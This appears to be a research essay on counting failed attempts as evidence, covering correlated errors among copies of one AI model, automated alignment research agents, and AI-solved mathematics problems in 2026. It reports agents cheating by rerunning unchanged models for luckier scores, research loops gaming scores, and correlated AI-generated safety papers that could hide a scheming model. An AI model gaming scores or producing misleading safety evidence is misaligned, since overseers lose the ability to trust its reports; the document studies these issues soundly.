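AI systems can already produce attempts much faster than people can. ARC's ELK contest drew 197 proposals in a few months. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports 1,601 methods that AI agents proposed for ten alignment problems, in runs of 48 hours or less. If each method counted as an independent attempt, a few days of failed work by AI systems would outweigh everything people have tried.

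Automated alignment researchers are AI agents that propose, run and score alignment experiments with little human direction. Copies of such an agent usually run on the same model, so they learned from the same text and have the same habits. They often read one another's results while they work. Human researchers who share a supervisor or a reading list are much less closely linked.

### Thirty copies of one model

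Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured how strongly the errors of language models correlate. They asked 15 models for rough estimates of quantities that few people know exactly, and collected about 350 answers from each model to each of 529 questions. Across questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906. By the formula for effective sample size, thirty such answers are equivalent to 1.1 independent ones. For answers from different models, the correlation was 0.591, so thirty are equivalent to 1.65 independent ones.

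The copies did not influence one another, and on any given question the random parts of their errors were unrelated. They were wrong together because every copy started from the model's mistaken estimate of the quantity. Eckhardt and Lee described the same pattern in software, where teams that never met failed on the same hard inputs. Averaging thirty answers reduced the typical error by only 1.7%, whereas averaging thirty answers without a shared mistake would have reduced it by about 75%.

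Three rounds of debate among the copies cut the spread of answers within a team by 93% but left the shared error almost unchanged.

These figures do not carry over directly to research, because estimating a quantity is much simpler and most of the models were small. But AI research ideas also tend to cluster. *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) compared ideas from five language models and five agent frameworks (the software that organises a model's steps) with human papers in the same research areas. On its measure of dissimilarity within a research area, the AI ideas scored 0.554 and the human papers 0.599. Comparing ideas from different models raised the AI score only to 0.570, about a third of the way to the human score.

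### Nine agents on one problem

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 work on weak-to-strong supervision, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. A stronger model learned from a weak model's judgments of which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. The score was 0 if the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it did as well as it would have after training on correct labels.

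Two of the human researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The nine agents reached 0.97 in five days for about $18,000. Each agent had its own computing environment, but they all posted findings to a shared forum and could copy one another's code.

Wen and colleagues tried two versions of the team. In one, each agent received a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) gives the examples of using interpretability tools and giving some training data more weight. In the other version, no agent received a direction.

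To track variety, Wen and colleagues had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families, such as self-training (in which a model learns from its own predictions), data filtering and ensembles of models. At each step they computed the entropy of the families the agents were working on. Nine agents in nine different families would give the maximum, 3.2 bits. The agents without directions quickly gathered in a few families, including self-training, and their entropy fell sharply. The agents with directions stayed spread out, improved faster and finished with a higher score.

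Both teams used the same model and the same kind of forum, so a vague hint at the start was enough to keep copies of one model from converging on the same ideas. Anthropic reports that, despite the collapse, the undirected team scored almost three times as much as the two people. There was only one team of each kind, so luck may explain part of the gap between them.

More detailed guidance worked worse in earlier tests, where Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas before any experiments began. The pool leaned heavily towards self-training, and many ideas that sounded principled did not work. Further rounds of sampling and debate reduced the skew but did not remove it. So a long list of ideas from one model is weak evidence that a field has many ideas to try.

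The methods were also less general than one would expect from their scores. The best one reached 0.94 on maths problems but 0.47 on coding problems, and the runner-up reached 0.75 on maths but lowered performance on code. Wen and colleagues then used Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's production training system to test a method that had scored 0.78 on the original task. It estimates which of the weak teacher's labels are wrong, partly from which answers the strong model already favours, and corrects them. The gain was half a point, which was within the noise, because the model's preferences on the production data were too weak to correct many labels.

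Wen and colleagues measured those leanings only by forcing a choice between A and B, and they suspect that a richer method would have done better. An analyst should therefore record the attempt as partly tested rather than refuted. The result may also matter for the agents' other methods, which Wen and colleagues found tend to exploit features of the models and data the agents worked with. One change of setting could therefore make many of them fail together.

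### 1,601 methods in a few families

Chen and colleagues studied ten well-known alignment failures, including sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into harmful answers). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel. They read a literature survey that other agents had prepared, proposed a method, trained a small model with it for about half an hour, and shared the score with the others. The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect one.

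On sycophancy, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, building on a published technique. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers, one labelled better than the other. Chen and colleagues attribute the convergence to the dominant literature on each problem.

The table applies the entropy count to the shares in an earlier version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Supervised fine-tuning means training on example answers, and self-distillation means training a model on its own improved outputs. The calculation treats the less common methods for each problem as one extra family.

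| Alignment failure | Methods | Most common training methods | Effective number of families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 44 | preference optimisation 100% | 1.0 |
| Sycophancy | 216 | self-distillation 98% | 1.1 |
| Power seeking | 125 | preference optimisation 95% | 1.2 |
| Privacy violation | 209 | supervised fine-tuning 96% | 1.2 |
| Prompt injection | 149 | supervised fine-tuning 94% | 1.3 |
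| Deception | 162 | supervised fine-tuning 90% | 1.4 |
| Hallucination | 200 | supervised fine-tuning 88% | 1.4 |
| Jailbreaks | 150 | supervised fine-tuning 59%, preference optimisation 38% | 2.2 |
| Social bias | 169 | preference optimisation 61%, supervised fine-tuning 34% | 2.3 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 177 | supervised fine-tuning 51%, preference optimisation 45% | 2.3 |

Even the higher figures overstate how varied the work was at any one time. On jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, the agents mostly used supervised fine-tuning until about halfway through, then switched to preference optimisation when it performed better.

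If solving sycophancy meant closing the whole gap, all 216 sycophancy methods failed. Counting them as independent attempts, each with a 5% chance of success, would lower confidence that the problem is solvable from 0.50 to about 0.00002. In the family model, with 212 methods in one family and four unrelated ones, confidence falls only to 0.39. This uses the same illustrative values as before, a 20% chance that a family is viable and a 25% chance of success within a viable one. The 212 methods alone would lower confidence to 0.44, so the other four account for nearly half the drop.

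Training method is a coarse basis for grouping, however, and Chen and colleagues also sorted the methods into seven to ten finer families for each problem. With these families, the entropy stayed near half its maximum on average, which for eight families means an effective number of about 2.8. All 44 methods for the reward hacking problem (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) used preference optimisation, yet by the finer sorting, reward hacking was one of three problems on which the agents kept exploring to the end. Neither sorting groups methods by the objections that would defeat them, so an analyst could reasonably treat the two results as a range.

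Scoring also encourages convergence. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) describes automated research loops that narrow to the kinds of edit that reliably raise the score, even when the underlying system has not improved. An agent that sees one method rising on the leaderboard has good reason to copy it.

### Does variety help?

In the work on weak-to-strong supervision, the more varied team scored higher. Chen and colleagues found no correlation between how broadly their agents explored and how well they did. They also compared three starting points on jailbreaks, with seven teams for each. Some teams started without a human idea, some gave all five agents the same idea from an experienced researcher, and some gave each agent a different one. All three groups did about equally well, with the teams without human ideas slightly ahead.

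One likely explanation is that the variety did not last. Teams that started with five different ideas had an initial entropy of 1.9 bits (3.7 effective families), compared with 1.5 bits (2.8 families) for teams that started with a shared idea. That advantage was gone within about twenty methods. In the second half of the runs, all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, or 1.3 effective families out of a possible eight. The agents were allowed to drop their starting idea if another clearly won, and all of them had read a survey of the same literature. The experiment therefore compared teams that all ended up trying few kinds of method, whereas Wen and colleagues' directed agents kept pursuing different ideas.

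The problems also differ. For jailbreaks and sycophancy, agents could make small improvements to published methods. For weak-to-strong supervision, the best of the published methods that the two human researchers tuned had recovered only 23% of the gap, so staying close to familiar ideas probably did more harm. If this is right, variety matters most on problems where the obvious approach fails, which are also the problems for which people would want to count failed attempts.

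Chen and colleagues may also have missed a benefit of variety because of how they compared the two quantities. They measured performance as the best score so far, which cannot fall, while variety drifted slightly down. The teams reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of a run. Comparing the two curves from the same run cannot show whether more variety would have led to a better result.

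To encourage originality, Chen and colleagues also repeated the sycophancy and power-seeking runs but allowed a method only if another model, which could search the web, rated it above 60 out of 100 for surprise. The novelty score of the winning method rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. On the benchmarks the agents were trying to improve, the filtered run did better than the original on sycophancy and about as well on power seeking. In a separate audit with simulated adversarial conversations, the novel method for power seeking was much safer than the original, but the novel method for sycophancy was worse than the original and barely improved on the untrained model.

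The filter doesn't guarantee more independent attempts, because it compares each method only with published work, not with the other methods in the run. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that a thousand ideas that each count as novel may fall into a handful of templates. An agent could pass the filter a hundred times with variations on one surprising idea.

### What independence costs

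Cutting agents off from one another is the most direct way to make their attempts independent. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum from a sycophancy run, the five agents closed 17.1% of the gap instead of 23.3%. Each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs under identical conditions differed by more than this, so it is unclear whether removing the forum reduced progress. A reduction is plausible, though, because agents that cannot see one another's failures will repeat them.

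A lower score also makes a failure weaker evidence that a problem is unsolvable. Suppose, for illustration, that five isolated agents each have a 5% chance of solving a solvable problem. If their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 23%, and five failures lower confidence in solvability from 0.50 to 0.44. If the same five agents would have a 30% chance as a team with a forum, the team's failure lowers confidence from 0.50 to 0.41. The team counts as a single attempt, but its failure is stronger evidence than the five separate failures because the team was more likely to succeed.

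Some arrangements may keep part of both advantages. *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which intermittent communication outperformed constant contact because it restored independent exploration. Another option is to run the whole search several times. *Fork-and-Flush* (2026) found that the programs an automated researcher submits during one run tend to stay within a small region of similar approaches (an "idea basin"). It then used the variation between separate runs to push an ongoing run out of its basin.

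### Different models, similar mistakes

Models from different companies can make the same mistakes, so using several of them may add fewer independent attempts than the number of models suggests. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company or with the same basic design had more errors in common. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed.

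Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar conclusion with a measure that corrects for chance agreement. The correction is needed because two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. After this correction, more capable models still made more similar mistakes. The researchers also found that models gave higher marks to other models that resembled them, even after allowing for accuracy.

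In Chen and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, checked the code for cheating and sorted the methods into families. A blind spot in that model could let a flawed method through, and could also lead it to group two different ideas together. A second sorter running on the same model would be a weak check because it could have the same blind spot.

The overlap is also large for forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, while the typical correlation among people is 0.1 to 0.3. At 0.77, three models count as 1.2 independent forecasters, compared with 2.1 for three people with a correlation of 0.2.

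Some differences between models predict how often they fail together, but an analyst who judges independence by reading the models' proposals may miss them. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by how similar their answers were in meaning and by how much space a compression program saves when it stores two models' answers together. The compression measure reflects shared patterns in how the models build text. Pairs whose answers differed most in meaning shared about as many failures on other tests as pairs whose answers differed least. By the compression measure, the most different pairs shared about half as many failures as the most similar ones, after correction for chance.

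Josef Chen (2026) proved in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that correlations between pairs of models do not determine how often all the models fail together, so even an accurate table of these correlations can mislead. Chen also gave 67 models the same 330 maths questions. All 67 were wrong on 17 of them, or 5.2%, although a standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted 2.3%. Because 17 is a small number, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 8%.

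The correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all of them fail together. Suppose models A, B and C are each wrong half the time, and the correlation between each pair's errors is zero. If all three are fully independent, they all fail one time in eight. If C is wrong exactly when A and B are both right or both wrong, they all fail one time in four. If C is wrong exactly when just one of A and B is wrong, they never all fail.

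### Shared errors in safety evidence

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that people could wrongly approve a dangerous AI system because AI agents have produced many results that all suggest it is safe, even if the agents are not trying to mislead anyone.

In their main example, an agent writes ten papers, each giving evidence that its successor is not scheming, meaning covertly pursuing a hidden goal. All ten may rest on the same theory of how AI agents behave. Suppose the chance of scheming is initially 20%, and the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong. Each paper would miss a scheming successor half the time if the theory is right, and always if it is wrong. After reading all ten, a reader who treats them as independent would put the chance of scheming at 0.06%. The correct figure is 2.5%, about 40 times higher, because if the theory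 is wrong, all ten papers would be reassuring even if the successor were scheming.

Bowkis and colleagues trace correlated errors to three sources: the agents' common weights and training, biases that human reviewers share, and assumptions and methods common across the research. The last two affect human research as well. They expect automation to make correlated errors worse, partly because agents can produce so many papers that nobody can trace how each depends on the others. Training agents to satisfy human judges also leaves the mistakes that judges are least likely to notice.

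They add that groups of papers can depend on one another even if no two papers are correlated, as in the example of A, B and C. These dependencies can also change suddenly. If a new system learned to influence its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would fail at once. They suggest borrowing from safety engineering, where analysts use networks of probabilities to map how pieces of evidence depend on one another. However, they do not think current methods of supervising AI handle this problem well.

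The evidence that AI research is more correlated than human research comes mostly from simpler tasks, such as forecasting and estimation. Wen and colleagues' directed team also shows that agents running on the same model can keep to different approaches. But people had already defined the problem, and the agents differed only in how they approached it. An error in the definition or in the scoring would have affected all nine agents.

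### Rules for counting

Automated researchers have one advantage for an analyst. Human researchers seldom publish their failures, whereas the agents' logs record every method and score. Chen and colleagues' agents also had to describe each method in a short paper before they saw its result, so an analyst can sort the methods by how they were supposed to work. With such a record, five rules avoid most of the overcounting:

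1. Remove repeats. Of the 39 methods that Chen and colleagues flagged as cheating, 26 re-ran an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score.
2. Count agents that can read one another's results as one team, and estimate the chance of success for the team as a whole. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) treats proposals from collaborating agents in a similar way, as products of a common history.
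3. Count starting directions by what the agents did. Directions that merged after twenty methods were separate only for those twenty.
4. Give a second model partial credit, based on how often it fails on the same problems as the first. A different company's name is not enough.
5. List everything that all the teams shared, such as the literature survey, the statement of the problem and the scoring system. Treat each item as a premise that could make every attempt fail.

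Suppose that 1,000 methods have failed, and that each starting direction had a 20% chance of being viable if the problem is solvable. A model that thoroughly works through a viable direction still misses the solution half the time, and if one model misses it, a second has a 75% chance of missing it too. The table shows how much the 1,000 failures should lower an initial confidence of 0.50 that the problem is solvable, depending on how they arose. The last column gives the number of independent failed attempts, each of which had a 5% chance of success, that would lower confidence by the same amount. All the figures are illustrative.

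| Source of the 1,000 methods | Confidence afterwards | Evidence-equivalent number |
|---|---|---|
| One model, one direction | 0.47 | 2 |
| One model, five directions | 0.37 | 10 |
| Two models, the same five directions | 0.34 | 13 |
| One model, ten directions | 0.26 | 21 |

Here, five new directions add much more than a second model, provided that the agents follow them. A second model would matter more if the first had a weakness that made it miss most viable ideas. An analyst could test for this by giving both models problems that people have already solved and comparing the solutions each one finds.

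## What happened to problems that resisted for decades

Giving an old problem to a different kind of solver can help show whether earlier attempts failed because of the problem or because of the people working on it. In 2026, AI companies did this with thousands of open problems in mathematics, including many that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

The most famous of these problems was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved it in November, working with the company's internal Claude models. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and counted 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months. That is more than from 1992 through 2025 combined, when no year had more than four. AI systems solved some of these problems alone, and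 people solved others with heavy help from AI.

The ranking measures fame, which is only a rough guide to how hard people have tried to solve a problem. Counting mentions favours problems with well-known names, and conjectures that other papers assume to be true, as hundreds did with the Riemann hypothesis. The 32% is also not a success rate per attempt, because the count leaves out how many of the 100 problems anyone attempted in those six months.

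### Success rates

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 problems, out of about 4,000 that it had given to an unreleased model, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solve 63% of the 372 problems and settle special cases of another 27%. The model therefore got a result on about 9% of the problems it was given and fully solved about 6%. OpenAI withdrew three proofs in the first few days and repaired fourteen, which hardly changes either figure.

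The table compares this with earlier efforts in 2026. The Erdős problems are questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed across his papers, and their figures come from Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. The August row is based on a rumour that the number theorist Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage, passed on in *OpenAI, updated* (2026).

| Effort | Problems tried | New results | Rate |
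|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, January | 700 Erdős problems | 4 | 0.6% |
| Google DeepMind, May | 353 Erdős problems | 9 | 2.5% |
| OpenAI, August (rumour) | about 500 | 10 | 2% |
| OpenAI, October, full solutions | about 4,000 | about 234 | 6% |
| OpenAI, October, all results | about 4,000 | 372 | 9% |

Each effort used a different set of problems, so the rising rate only partly reflects better models. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had earlier announced a 45% success rate. A gap that large is probably due in large part to which problems were in each set.

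In January the DeepMind team also found old solutions to nine of the Erdős problems, more than twice as many as it solved itself. Those nine had been considered open only because nobody had noticed the solutions, so it is worth searching the literature before counting failures on an old problem.

The October results took surprisingly little work, on average the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. This fits badly with the idea that every problem has a fixed threshold of effort. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere on a logarithmic scale from one person-year to a million. If mathematicians have already spent 1,000 person-years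 on a problem, one more has about a 1 in 7,000 chance of solving it. Even if three hours of the model's time were equivalent to a year of a mathematician's, a success rate of 6% to 9% is hundreds of times higher than this idea predicts.

The argument is much weaker for neglected problems. If people had spent only one person-year on a problem, the same scale would give a second person-year a 5% chance of solving it. Many of the 4,000 may have been closer to this case, since some open problems have had very few serious attempts.

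But neglect cannot be the whole explanation, because important problems were solved more often than others. Leech and colleagues count 90 of the top 500 problems on a list from the website ProofAtlas among the October results, a rate of 18%. Language models ranked the problems by comparing pairs of them for importance, according to ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026). Famous problems were solved about twice as often as the rest, perhaps because a new solver has more existing theory to use.

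### Hilbert's tenth problem over the rationals

One of the October results concerns a problem where much of the earlier work had relied on the same step. In 1900 David Hilbert asked for a procedure that could decide whether any polynomial equation with integer coefficients has a solution in integers. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed a proof that no such procedure exists. The same question about solutions in fractions stayed open. The two questions can have different answers for the same equation. For example, 2x = 1 has a solution in fractions but none in integers.

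The obvious plan was to carry the 1970 result over to fractions, in three steps:

1. Find an equation containing a letter t that has a solution in fractions exactly when t is an integer. Mathematicians call this an existential definition of the integers inside the rationals.
2. Take any equation about integers and attach a copy of this test to each unknown. The combined system has a solution in fractions exactly when the original equation has one in integers.
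3. Conclude that a procedure for fractions would also work for integers, which Matiyasevich's proof rules out.

Nobody managed the first step, and a conjecture that Barry Mazur proposed in 1992 implies that no such definition exists. According to Leech and colleagues, the model's proof that no procedure exists for fractions avoids defining the integers. The proof is 62 pages long and uses two other new theorems from the same release.

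The new proof shows that the step was unnecessary, which is enough to explain how the problem could be solvable while attempts on the main route kept failing. It does not show that the step is impossible. If it is, every attempt that depended on the step was bound to fail, and fifty years of such failures were evidence only against the definition.

Some number theorists had taken a different route. In 2003 Bjorn Poonen proved that no procedure exists for some number systems between the integers and the rationals. These systems allow fractions but restrict which primes can divide the denominator. He used points on an elliptic curve, a type of cubic equation, to represent the integers. One of the two theorems behind the new proof is also about elliptic curves.

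So whether the new proof belongs to a new family depends on how an analyst words the old premise. The proof falls outside the old family if the premise is "Define the integers inside the rationals", but might well fall inside it if the premise is "Represent the integers somehow, then use the 1970 result". Leech and colleagues were surveying hundreds of results at once, and specialists may later describe the proof's connection with earlier work differently.

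### When everyone expected the wrong answer

Sometimes the shared assumption was that the conjecture was true. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the number grows barely faster than n, and most mathematicians believed him. In May 2026 an OpenAI model found a counterexample using algebraic number theory, a distant branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem. Every earlier attempt to prove the conjecture was therefore bound to fail, whatever its method.

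Quanta Magazine reports that within weeks, four mathematicians used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture, about how fast sums and products of a set of numbers must grow. One new idea led to both results, so successes can be correlated as well as failures. The 372 October results therefore probably contain far fewer than 372 separate ideas.

Some of the ideas were not new either. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes his trick of replacing a geometric shape with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. The trick and two papers that rely on it appeared in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. If this is typical, mathematicians already had many of the pieces but had not put them together. That is a milder failure than the one Stanford described, in which nobody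 has conceived of the right idea.

Specialists' expectations had a mixed record, judging by the examples in Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*:

- Almost nobody doubted that random choices give no real advantage to a computer with very little memory (L = BPL). The model proved it.
- Many researchers doubted the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that a large class of optimisation problems is hard even to solve approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on it for many years, never did, and the model proved her right.
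- Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked in 2007 whether a quantum computer could efficiently carry out any operation on its qubits if it had access to the right oracle. Most people expected the answer to be no, and it is yes.

In all three cases, people had failed for years to solve the problem. Their failures did not settle what the answer would be, and specialists were often confident for other reasons, such as consistency with related results.

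### Did the new proofs get around known barriers?

In November Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP. *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) describes the problem as a warm-up for P versus NP that had been open since the late 1970s. The theorem concerns the permanent of a matrix, which has the same formula as the determinant but with every minus sign changed to a plus. A computer can find the determinant with relatively few additions and multiplications, but the number needed for the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the matrix.

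A correct proof must avoid any barrier that has itself been proved. For example, in 2016 Peter Bürgisser, Christian Ikenmeyer and Greta Panova proved that one form of geometric complexity theory, a long-running programme for separating the permanent from the determinant, could not succeed. Any proof of that separation must therefore work some other way.

The answer is less clear for barriers that depend on an unproved condition. Complexity theorists had proposed an algebraic version of the natural proofs barrier, under which no proof of a certain common type can establish VP ≠ VNP if small algebraic circuits can imitate random polynomials well enough. Either the new proof is not of that type or the condition is false, and we cannot tell which from the truth of the theorem alone. If the condition is false, the barrier never existed, and some researchers may have abandoned a sound approach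 because of it.

Moshkovitz had the same question about the Unique Games proof. She complained that the paper used earlier work without discussing "why it can be used despite impossibility results". The proof also replaces the codes that earlier researchers had used with a strange recursive one. She still thinks there may be a proof that uses a more natural code, which would mean that earlier researchers had the right approach and only failed to finish it.

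When Aaronson wrote in October, hardly anybody understood any of the new proofs. Mathematicians will have to read them before anyone can make the most useful comparison here, between the premises of each successful proof and those of the failed attempts before it.

### A rough value for v

Most of the calculations with the family model set v, the chance that a family is viable, to 0.2 without evidence. The results in mathematics allow a rough estimate. If we treat the AI model as one new family of attempts, tried on about 4,000 problems after the older families had failed, it got results on 9% of them, which suggests setting v to 0.09.

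If the problem is solvable, nine exhausted families would then all fail with probability 0.91^9, or 0.43. Confidence that it is solvable falls from 0.50 to 0.30, compared with 0.12 when v is 0.2. The table shows results for the other rates. The family counts match three of the ways of sorting the ELK proposals, and the confidence figures are all illustrative.

| Source of the rate | v | 3 families | 9 families | 16 families |
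|---|---|---|---|---|
| August rumour | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| October, full solutions | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.27 |
| October, all results | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| October, ProofAtlas top 500 | 0.18 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| djbinder's 100 problems | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.002 |

With nine families, confidence ranges from 0.45 to 0.03, depending on which set of problems the rate comes from. The last row is the least suitable because several companies and many mathematicians attacked those problems, some of them at great expense, so the row gives the chance that at least one of many efforts succeeded.

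There is a deeper difficulty with the whole table. The attempts in a family share an assumption, but the model's attempts on 4,000 unrelated problems have only a solver in common. The success rate may also be too low or too high to serve as v:

- The model may have had the right idea and failed to carry it out. If it succeeded only half the time when its approach could have worked, v would be about 0.18.
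- A single run may have tried several ideas. If each run covered five families, a rate of 9% would imply that v was only about 0.02 for each.
- People usually try the most promising ideas first. The rate measures a latecomer's chance on problems that had already defeated the obvious approaches, so v could be higher for the first families that anyone tried on a new problem, such as those in the ELK contest.

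OpenAI could narrow this down by publishing more about the failures. Leech and colleagues found prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten results. For the rest, outsiders cannot tell how many ideas the model tried before it found a proof or gave up.

### The problems that did not fall

About nine in ten of the problems that OpenAI posed remained unsolved, even with a new and very capable solver. This gives some support to taking long failure seriously, but one short attempt is not much evidence about any of the roughly 3,600 problems that remain. If the model had a 9% chance of solving a solvable problem, its failure lowers confidence that the problem is solvable from 0.50 to 0.48.

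Failures by AI systems have also gone out of date quickly. A commenter on the newsletter Understanding AI, discussing OpenAI's ten August results, recalled that Noam Brown of OpenAI had mentioned trying the Millennium Prize problems without success. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the company began training a new model on 28 August, and by 21 September that model had resolved one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, along with more than 100 other long-standing questions. Xiaolei Wu, one of the mathematicians who wrote to Proofs and Prompts, had tried many times to settle a well-known question about Thompson's group F with ChatGPT before the October release answered it. Wu was relieved that at least one famous problem in the field, the Whitehead conjecture, was not on the list.

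Knowing that a problem has long gone unsolved can cause attempts to fail. Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, who solved several Erdős problems with AI, noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so they learned to describe the problems as easier than they were. Some human failures may have a similar cause. One suggestion is that alignment researchers avoid ideas they imagine MIRI has already tried.

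Counterexamples are better evidence for the pessimists. Leech and colleagues count 78 among the 372 results, or 21%. In those cases people had failed to prove a statement because it was false, so an observer who took their failures as a sign that no proof existed would have been right. If all 78 were full solutions, they would make up a third of the problems that the model fully solved. djbinder found similar proportions among the 300 most famous problems, where counterexamples were about a fifth of AI results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. The share therefore does not seem to come from AI systems being unusually good at refuting statements.

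If alignment followed these figures, the answer to an old question would fairly often be that the thing people wanted does not exist. The actual share of problems without a solution could easily be higher or lower, because mathematicians choose which statements to conjecture, usually after checking many examples and often with a good heuristic reason to believe them, and nobody has selected alignment problems that way.

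Famous problems are a selected set in other ways too. Questions answered within a year never become famous open problems, and those that turn out to be confused tend to disappear from the lists. OpenAI also chose the 4,000 problems itself. In Proofs and Prompts, Henry Wilton objected that the company had not explained how it selected them or how often its attempts failed. The total now gives an overall failure rate, but a rate for each field would be more useful. Quanta Magazine notes that number theory, combinatorics and graph theory have been more accessible to language models than other areas, so the overall rate may hide large differences between fields.

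### Exact statements and checkable answers

Mathematics suits this kind of test because it is usually clear whether somebody has succeeded. It is especially clear for the open problems in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* collection, which its designers chose so that a computer program can check any proposed solution. One is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a grid of 668 rows and columns filled with 1 and −1 in which every two rows agree in exactly half their places. Finding one is very hard, but a computer could check a candidate almost instantly.

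A general proof is harder to check, but mathematicians can write it in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer verify each step. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the October results came with a complete Lean proof. Mathematicians can therefore accept a theorem that nobody understands yet, as Brumfiel (2026) described in *The math community reacts to an AI-generated solution to a century-old math problem*. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the meaning of the original problem. For the new result on the zeta function, the function at the centre of the Riemann hypothesis, the formal statement is only nine lines long and uses a standard definition. For some of Erdős's questions, Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that collects them, first had to decide what Erdős had been asking.

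Alignment problems usually lack both advantages. ARC's statement of ELK is unusually careful, yet people still disagreed about what it allowed. A proposal that survives every known counterexample is not a solution, because someone may find a new one. If an AI system wrote 4,000 ELK proposals overnight, people would have to search for a counterexample to each. The benchmarks that Chen and colleagues used can score thousands of methods automatically, but a high score on a sycophancy benchmark does not solve sycophancy, whereas finding a Hadamard matrix of order 668 would settle whether one exists.

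Some parts of alignment are closer to mathematics. Thornley's shutdown theorems have exact conditions, and an AI system could look for a useful agent that violates one of them. The experience of 2026 applies most directly to questions like that. Even there, an existence proof may not help much. Aaronson points out that some uses of the new result about oracles would require an efficient way to build the oracle. A proof that a safe training method exists would have the same limitation if nobody could find the method.

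Imperfect checking also makes success rates hard to compare. Suppose a new kind of solver solved 9% of a set of alignment problems, the same share that OpenAI's model solved in mathematics. If people recognised only half of the real solutions and wrongly accepted 5% of the failures, they would count about 9% of the problems as solved, and about half of those would be wrong.
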